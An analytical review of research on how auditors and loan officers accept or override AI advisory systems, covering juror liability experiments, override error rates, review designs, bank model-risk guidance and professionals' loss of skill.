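Newer experiments disagree about whether AI makes jurors harsher on auditors, but two found that it does. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, studied audits in which software had found more exceptions than the team could check. Jurors considered the auditors more negligent when AI chose which exceptions to follow up than when members of the team did. They were harshest when AI made the choice and no auditing standard covered such analytics. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* also reports more negligence verdicts when AI performed a procedure, particularly a complex one, because jurors trusted the approach less.

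*Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) reports contrary evidence. When auditors had given the client's internal controls a clean opinion, jurors found the auditors more negligent for using traditional sampling than for using advanced analytics. When auditors had warned that the controls were inadequate, jurors blamed them less, regardless of the method used.

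In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether a person or AI performed the audit procedures and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent of its client. Signs of a conflict of interest affected jurors' judgements of liability less when the firm had used AI. Jurors continued to see the auditor as objective, and so kept more trust in the audit.

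This means only that a suspicious relationship did less damage when AI had done the work, not that AI lowers an auditor's liability in general. Libby and Witz, in *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, present AI as a possible solution for firms that want both good relations with clients and a reputation for objectivity. But jurors may be too easily reassured, because an auditor who wants to please a client can still choose the system's inputs or override an inconvenient answer.

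The AI experiments may disagree partly because they study different uses of technology. AI picked a sample in one, performed a whole procedure in others, and was at most a possible component in the analytics study. As described, none had an auditor override an AI system's figure for an estimate. They indicate how jurors react to AI in an audit, but Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton's older experiment is closer to the auditor's choice between accepting and overriding.

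Researchers have tested that choice more directly in medicine. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once. In another experiment, reported in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, participants supported physicians who had followed AI advice, even when it was wrong and harmed the patient. Auditors might benefit from similar evidence of care, such as the senior's own figure in the warehouse record, but jurors may not treat a bank's investors as they treat a patient.

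#### Uncertain estimates and lawyers' predictions

Auditors' lawyers settle most lawsuits before a verdict, so their beliefs about jurors matter as much as the jurors do. *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk?* (Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey, 2023) summarises an experiment by Pickerd and Piercey (2021) with 87 attorneys and 218 college students, who acted as mock jurors. Both groups read that an auditor had missed an overvaluation of a gravel company's custom-built machinery. The students rated the auditor's negligence from 1 to 10, and the attorneys predicted those ratings.

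The case described the valuation as either precise or very uncertain. The income statement showed the misstated item either on its own line or combined with other items.

| Uncertainty and presentation | Jurors' average rating | Attorneys' average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low, separate line | 6.07 | 4.72 |
| Low, combined | 5.05 | 4.28 |
| High, separate line | 5.57 | 4.95 |
| High, combined | 5.46 | 5.65 |

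Attorneys expected jurors to be harsher when uncertainty was high (p = 0.048), so they planned larger concessions in settlement talks. But across both presentations, the jurors' averages were almost identical, at 5.56 for low uncertainty and 5.51 for high. Jurors were more lenient under high uncertainty only when the item had its own line, though Fingland and colleagues emphasise this result.

A firm may therefore pay more to settle a case about a patent or an illiquid loan than a jury would have awarded. That could also make the firm want its auditors to follow approved systems more closely on the most uncertain items, where the evidence for those systems is often weakest.

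According to Gies College of Business (2024), lawyers for investors prefer jurors to rely on nontechnical information, while auditors' lawyers need them to engage with the technical evidence. A careful entry about warehouse prices helps only if jurors follow it. In *The Litigator's Lens*, Peecher and Zhou (2025) draw on interviews with 39 very experienced litigators to argue that auditors should take a broader view of litigation risk. Even a good audit leaves some risk, because jurors may respond to things other than the quality of the audit. Peecher advises auditors to consider where a trial would take place.

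#### Decided cases

Actual lawsuits provide little direct guidance on advisory systems. Financier Worldwide's *Accountants' liability* describes a negligence claim against the audit firm PwC that reached trial in August 2016. The parties settled after 11 days of testimony, so the jury never decided whether PwC was liable.

In a Canadian case reported by Mondaq, two experts disagreed about whether an auditor should have rated the risk of fraud as high. The trial judge rejected one expert's opinion after inferring that the two had reviewed different files. The appeal court found no justification for that inference and ordered a new trial because it could not tell from the evidence which expert to believe. Mondaq's account does not mention an advisory system, but the case shows that a court may find it as hard as an audit team does to choose between two expert opinions, and that it needs a sound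 reason for its choice.

### When the defensible choice is not the accurate one

The prospect of a lawsuit can influence auditors' judgement. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, gave 118 audit practitioners a recommendation from a decision aid. The practitioners relied on it more when the client's internal controls were weak or the risk of a lawsuit was high. When both risks were high, reliance rose further, even though the practitioners had less confidence in their decisions.

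The aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, another account of the experiment, reports that practitioners who relied heavily on the aid thought this would help them defend their judgement in court. They may have been right, given what Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton found about jurors, but they were following bad advice on the audits where a mistake would matter most.

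A simple model shows how far the two aims can diverge. Suppose that either the auditor's figure or the system's is right, and the auditor wants only to minimise expected blame. The auditor should then override the system only if the probability that their own figure is right exceeds

blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrongly following)

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it bring equal blame, a self-protective auditor will override only when more than 50% sure of their own figure, and the most defensible choice is also the one most likely to be right. If a wrong override brings twice as much blame, the threshold rises to 67%, so an auditor who is 60% sure of their own figure will follow the system even though it is more likely to be wrong. If jurors distrust AI so much that wrongly following it brings twice as much blame, the threshold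 falls to 33%, and the auditor will override too often.

A good record might bring the threshold closer to 50% by reducing the blame for a reasoned override. However, auditors can still be blamed when they follow the rules. For example, regulators allow auditors to use the work of a client's internal auditors, but *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?* found that jurors considered auditors more negligent for doing so on audits with several locations.

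It can still be sensible for an auditor to depart from a system's advice because of the consequences of an error. *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids* (Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei, 1997) studied auditors who had an aid for predicting management fraud. The consequences of errors changed how much the auditors relied on the aid, and some deliberately shifted away from its advice. They were planning an audit, not judging an accounting estimate.

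Planning decisions should take the cost of mistakes into account. Suppose an aid puts the chance of fraud at 10% and recommends an ordinary audit plan. If extra work costs $100,000 and would prevent a $5 million loss from an undetected fraud, its expected benefit is $500,000, and the auditor should do it even if the aid's prediction is accurate. The expected loss on a loan, by contrast, does not depend on what a mistake would cost the auditor. A high risk of litigation is a good reason to order a new appraisal of a warehouse, but not to change the estimate of its value.

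## Setting up advisory AI so that professionals can correct it

Suppose an advisory system assesses 100 loans and gets 85 right. An auditor reviews every answer, and the firm relies on this review to catch errors. Whenever the auditor overrides a wrong answer, the replacement is correct.

| System's answer | Auditor accepts | Auditor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Right (85 loans) | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong (15 loans) | 12 | 3 |

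The final answers are right on 80 + 3 = 83 loans, two fewer than if nobody had reviewed the system's work.

To notice this, a firm has to track two error rates. The false override rate is the share of the system's right answers that the auditor overrides, here 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%. The missed error rate is the share of its wrong answers that the auditor accepts, here 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *w* the false override rate and *m* the missed error rate, then

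final accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Review adds value only if the auditor corrects more errors than they introduce. An auditor who still changes five right answers to wrong ones has to correct at least six of the 15 wrong answers. If the auditor still corrects only three, they can introduce no more than two new errors.

The overall acceptance rate does not show any of this. The auditor above accepted 92 of the 100 answers. Another auditor who accepted all 85 right answers and seven wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate but a final accuracy of 93%.

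A more accurate system makes the reviewer's job harder. If the system were right on 95 loans and the auditor's two error rates stayed the same, the auditor would correct one error but change between five and six right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy would fall to about 90%. The error rates may also get worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so a better system can lead to worse joint results.

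For allowances, the firm should also measure both kinds of error in money, because loans differ in size. And an auditor who rightly rejects the system's figure can still replace it with a worse one.

### What lenders' overrides have achieved

Researchers can study lenders' overrides in detail because lenders record both the system's recommendation and the final loan. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model recommends whether to approve each application and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

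The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers' changes to the AI's terms raised the company's profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan. But the changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, and the worst losses were about twice as large as the best gains.

Officers added more when their notes contained facts the model lacked. One officer noted that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, and another noted that a client's two daughters were willing to support the business. Officers added less when the borrower came from their own hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and in the last working hour on Fridays. They also added less when the borrower had loans from other lenders. Chen and colleagues suggest the model handles such complicated cases better.

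The small average gain is weak evidence that officers are good at spotting bad borrowers. They approved about 27% more credit than the AI recommended, and the larger amounts account for most of the difference in profit. Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned on the AI's terms, and they assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively. An auditor wants to know how much a bank will lose, and can learn little about that from a sample with almost no losses.

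Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019) provide better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned discretion at random. They studied 428 companies that sell to customers on credit and use a machine-generated score to set credit limits. Half received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Customers of the companies with the slider later had better payment behaviour and credit scores than customers of the companies without it.

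The improvement came entirely from private customers that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Discretion made no clear difference for other customers. When suppliers competed for a customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained more orders.

In both studies, overrides helped most when people knew something relevant that the system did not. A radiology experiment suggests the same. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the case did.

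Professionals sometimes use the final say well. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied investment advice with a large European savings bank, and their results ran contrary to the concern that people override AI inefficiently. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of errors. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

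### Recording a first judgement

One way to find the system's errors is to have the auditor record a judgement before seeing its answer. Suppose an auditor working alone would be right on 80 of the 100 loans, the system is right on 85, and their errors are independent. If each loan either needs an allowance or does not, the results are:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor right | 68 | 12 |
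| Auditor wrong | 17 | 3 |

The auditor and the system disagree on 29 loans, which include 12 of the system's 15 errors, so the firm can look for errors there. The auditor should not insist on their own view every time, because the system is right on 17 of the 29. Comparing their judgments will reveal less if both rely on the same data.

Some experimental evidence supports having professionals work without the system first. Seow (2011), cited in *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025), found that novices who had to explore on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on a system. This suggests that seeing the output early can narrow what people look for, although Seow did not test accounting estimates.

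The obvious drawback is time. At 30 minutes a file, first judgements on 900 loans would take 450 hours, so a firm might require them only for the largest loans and a random sample of the rest. People may also be reluctant to change a judgement once they have made it. Carter and Hersh (2020), cited in *Managers versus Machines* (2022), worked with a large bank and found that most managers did not change their beliefs when they saw insights from an algorithm. An auditor who has committed to a figure in writing may be at least as reluctant to change it.

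Auditors also usually know management's figure before they make a first judgement. Making that judgement before consulting the system protects them against following the system too closely, but not against following management's figure.

### Showing a range or a single figure

Suppose the system's best estimate of an allowance is $0.4 million, with a range from $0.3 million to $0.5 million, and management has recorded $0.3 million. An auditor who sees only the best estimate has a $0.1 million difference to explain. Seeing the range as well may lead the auditor to conclude that there is no difference, which is correct only if every amount in the range is a reasonable outcome.

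A single figure has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show the auditor which answers need the most checking. Showing both helps only if the auditor knows how to use the extra information. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants whose software showed how confident it was in each answer. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept answers that the software had flagged as uncertain.

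A warning can also prompt the wrong override. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who sees a credit prediction flagged as uncertain. The lender may still accept a wrong prediction, or may reject an applicant whom the model correctly rated as low risk. The paper cites evidence that most lenders' overrides either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups.

The reasons behind a figure may be more useful than a warning. When evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment could see which factors the algorithm had emphasised, their overrides were more selective and more effective, though not much more frequent. They were better at noticing when the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. For example, a system might rate a borrower as a high default risk while listing rising cash flow and falling debt as the main factors, a conflict that a reviewer could not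 notice from the rating alone.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

In the example with a first judgement, the auditor and the system disagree on 29 loans. If a second person reads those files and picks the right answer on 23 of them, final accuracy is 68 + 23 = 91%. The second person has to be right on at least 18 to beat the system's own 85%. Someone who always sides with the system also gets 85%, so the firm pays for 29 extra reviews without improving on the system's accuracy.

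The second person should therefore be able to learn something new, for instance by requesting a fresh appraisal, and should have no personal interest in the answer. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that people with hometown ties or approval targets should not do the job. In an audit, the same reasoning counts against the manager who has to negotiate the adjustment with the client. A reviewer who does not know which figure came from the system and which from the auditor can't favour either source, although the supporting documents may reveal which is which.

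This arrangement can also discourage overrides. If only disagreeing with the system leads to an extra review, a busy senior has a reason to agree. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found a mild version of this in audit firms, where AI tools were generally optional but managers who did not use them had to explain why. The firms treated the explanations as feedback for improving the tools.

A firm can reduce this incentive by also sending some agreed answers for review. It might then find some of the three loans that the auditor and the system both got wrong. But a random sample of ten of the 71 agreed loans has only a 37% chance of including at least one of them, so the firm would have to combine results from many audits to estimate how common such errors are.

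### Comparing overrides with later outcomes

The firm can calculate both error rates if it records what the bank eventually collected alongside the system's answers and the auditors' judgements. The record has to include the answers that auditors accepted, because a list of overrides contains none of the errors that auditors missed.

Lu recommends that banks decide who has authority over each decision, set rules for when people can override the AI, and regularly review how overrides affect both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected loans. In the field experiment, working with the algorithm mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing risky approvals. A review of defaults alone would not have shown this benefit.

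Auditors are better placed than lenders to learn from outcomes. A lender usually doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the Chinese company cannot even keep information on rejected applications. An auditor assesses loans the bank has already made, so the outcome eventually becomes known regardless of what allowance the auditor accepted.

Overrides are hard to judge because the results come late and there are few cases. In the opening example, three of the auditor's eight overrides were right. With so few cases, the auditor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. A firm would need about 60 overrides to establish that a rate of 37.5% is below half. At eight overrides per 100 loans, that means roughly 750 loans. By the time those loans have matured, the system and the team may both have changed.

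How a firm uses the log also affects how people behave. From July 2024, the Chinese company explicitly evaluated officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, the facts that officers gathered added more to profit. Personal ties and targets did less damage, but apparent algorithm aversion and fatigue did more. Being held responsible for outcomes may have led officers to intervene more where they had little to contribute. A log could also become evidence in a lawsuit, which might make auditors write their reasons for lawyers instead of colleagues.

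### Withdrawing approval, and the rules for banks

A log of last year's overrides is little help in judging a new version of the model, or its use on a client that has moved into construction lending. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which changes suspend its approval of the tool, because a team relying on it near a deadline has a strong incentive to call a change minor.

Banks have the same problem with the models they use for their allowances. On 17 April 2026, three US supervisors issued guidance that replaced the 2011 framework. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it sound practice to compare a model's output with actual outcomes and to monitor whether changes in clients, products or markets have affected its performance. If the results deviate materially, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The bank should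 also consider further analysis before using a model for a new purpose.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise and independence to judge the model and enough standing to get it changed. An audit senior who finds a fault in the firm's loan model may have the expertise and independence but not the standing. Where a model depends heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends comparing the model's results with actual outcomes to evaluate that judgement too. The same reasoning supports comparing overrides with outcomes.

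Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

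The guidance does not cover fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which might exclude some traditional expert systems. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, though banks still have to decide how to control them. The guidance would therefore cover a machine-learning model that calculates an allowance, but not a language model that writes the argument for that allowance. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

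The guidance is for banks and does not bind their auditors. But an auditor testing how management arrived at the allowance can ask the bank for its comparison of past estimates with outcomes.

The main difficulty with withdrawing approval is that somebody then has to do the work without the system. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite Asatiani and colleagues (2020), who found that people who had performed a task with a system could no longer do it on their own once the system was gone. A firm whose staff have lost that ability cannot easily stop using the tool, even if it formally withdraws approval.

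### Technology dominance and loss of skill

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when professionals rely on intelligent systems and how this affects their judgement. Leading professional firms had abandoned such systems even though the systems could have reduced labour costs. In Seethamraju and Hecimovic's summary, professionals rely on a system less when they have expertise in the task, and more when the task is complex, when they are familiar with the system, or when it approaches the problem much as they do.

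The theory implies that the people who rely on a system most are often the least able to correct it. Suppose a system values a half-finished office building at the $8 million spent on it so far. An auditor who has handled construction loans knows that buyers usually pay much less than cost for an unfinished building, but a new auditor may check that the invoices add up to $8 million and accept the figure.

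Experienced auditors may then forget skills they no longer practise, and new auditors may never learn them. Sutton and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 to include the design of the system. They argued that heavy use of less transparent systems leads users to develop poorer knowledge of the task.

The experiments that Seethamraju and Hecimovic review mostly fit the theory's account of novices. Jensen and colleagues (2010) found that novices relied on a system more than experts did. In a study by Arnold and colleagues (2006), novices overreacted and made more biased decisions than experts. In tax work, Masselli and colleagues (2002) found that a system's prompts led novices to make harmful decisions, whereas Noga and Arnold (2002) found that experienced users took in the prompts without overreacting.

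Novices may not realise that they need help. Dowling and Leech (2014) studied a system that tightly controlled how auditors worked at a large audit firm. Junior auditors felt that the system made them better auditors because it made tasks easy to complete. They had learned to operate the tool, but that does not mean they had learned to make the judgement.

Arnold and colleagues (2023) found that systems could reduce the loss of skill by showing explanations automatically and matching them to the user's level of knowledge. However, many of these studies concern older decision aids. Novices are also not always wrong to rely more on a system. If a novice judges 60 of 100 loans correctly and the system judges 85 correctly, the novice should usually follow the system, but the firm then loses the chance that the novice will one day catch the 15 the system gets wrong.

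#### What audit firms report

Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about AI in auditing: seven audit partners, four managers or auditors, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional body. The interviewees knew about these risks but thought firms could manage them by limiting tools to narrow tasks, training staff and keeping the process visible. In some tests of expenses, for example, AI did the first check and an auditor reviewed the results. One large firm's platform had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries.

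One partner said that giving AI the routine work deprives auditors of the experience they need for harder work, but giving it the high-judgement work leaves them out of practice in judgement. The partner also thought that the skills behind repetitive tasks might become obsolete without harm.

Each view could be right for different tasks. An auditor does not need to add up columns by hand to judge a loan, but reading 200 loan files may be how they learn to recognize an unusual one. The interviews cannot show which view is right for which task, because Seethamraju and Hecimovic asked about skill but did not measure it, and most interviewees were describing their own firms' policies. The researchers say that the firms' confidence may appear optimistic.

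A firm could measure its auditors' skill by giving them a few old loans each year to assess without the system. If their accuracy fell over several years while their results with the system stayed the same, the firm would know, before a bad estimate revealed it, that it was losing its ability to correct the system.

### Accountants and audit firms that use AI

Choi and Xie combined survey answers from 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. Their monthly accounts were ready 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers used 12% more separate accounts. The share of time heavy users spent on data entry was 8.5 percentage points lower, or about 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week.

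*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes the figures most relevant to estimates. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for sorting transactions and 3% less for accruals, which record costs before the bill arrives and often require an estimate. Experienced accountants seem to have handed more of the routine work to AI and kept more of the judgement for themselves.

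These figures do not show that AI caused the gains. Choi and Xie point out in their trial registration that the firms in the field data had chosen to use AI and may already have been better organised. Almost all the surveyed accountants used one company's software. A more detailed ledger is also not necessarily more accurate, since a bookkeeper can misclassify a meal as easily with 50 accounts as with ten.

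In a pilot experiment with random assignment, participants with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately, which gives some support for a causal effect. But a bookkeeper can often compare a transaction with a receipt. According to Murray, accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and little for audit or valuation. Even so, 62% of those surveyed worried about AI-generated errors.

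Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 employee profiles from the 36 largest US audit firms, covering 2010 to 2019, to see which firms hired people with AI skills. They then compared this hiring with restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

When an audit firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation over three years, its clients were 5.0% less likely to issue a restatement. The likelihood was 1.9% lower for restatements involving accruals and revenue, and 1.4% lower for material restatements. Audit fees were 0.9% lower the following year. The benefits were more closely associated with hiring across the firm than with hiring in the local office, which fits what 17 audit partners told the researchers about firms developing AI centrally.

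This is encouraging but indirect evidence about reliance. Fedyk and colleagues measured whom the firms employed, not what auditors did with a system's advice, and firms that hire AI specialists may be improving in other ways. Restatements are also weak evidence about estimates. If a bank's allowance was reasonable at the time but losses turn out higher, the bank records the difference in the later period and does not restate. The data end before firms began using today's language models.

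Fedyk and colleagues found that the same increase in AI workers was associated with 5.7% fewer junior employees after three years and 11.8% fewer after four, but with no significant reduction among managers or partners. Choi and Xie's results suggest that experienced people are the ones who notice doubtful output, and most of today's experienced auditors started as juniors. Firms that hire fewer juniors may therefore have fewer people with the skill to correct a system ten years later. MIT Sloan's account of Choi and Xie's research raises the related question of how organisations should prepare for a generation of accountants who have never worked without AI.

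### Which audit findings apply to lending

Some patterns from audit experiments also appear in lending. One of the Chinese company's loan officers told Chen and colleagues that people with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model. Auditors expressed similar doubts about their firm's system. Incentives also distort overrides in both fields. A loan officer behind on a target and an audit senior who expects a manager to dislike an adjustment both have reasons for a decision that have nothing to do with the borrower.

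Other findings depend on how audits work. An auditor usually chooses between the system's figure and one that management is defending. A loan officer at the Chinese company instead starts with the AI's recommendation and, for 69% of approved loans, an interest rate suggested by the employee who handled the application. Auditors discount a system more when management has used a structured process, but this finding may not apply to ordinary lending decisions because the employee's suggestion concerns only the interest rate. It is more likely to apply to a bank's internal credit review, where a reviewer challenges a grade that the lending department wants to keep.

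Layered review also matters. The loan officers made the final decision themselves, so they had less need than auditors to guess what a manager and then a partner would accept. Adding a second reviewer to a lending process could lead officers to do some of the same guessing, especially if they know the reviewer's preferences.

Auditors and lenders differ most in how quickly they get feedback. A lender with thousands of short loans can see within months whether its officers' changes made money, and can give more discretion to those whose changes did. An auditor of a large property loan may wait years for one outcome and may have moved to another client by then. Findings from audit research on how descriptions, explanations and supervisors influence reliance are therefore most likely to apply to other decisions with slow feedback, such as valuing a private company. They are less certain to apply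 to consumer loans, where a lender can show its staff how often the system has been right.

The aims also differ. A supplier in Costello and colleagues' experiment could reasonably accept a riskier customer in exchange for more orders. An auditor who overrides a loss estimate cannot offset higher risk with more business, because the allowance has to reflect the expected loss even if the loan was worth making.
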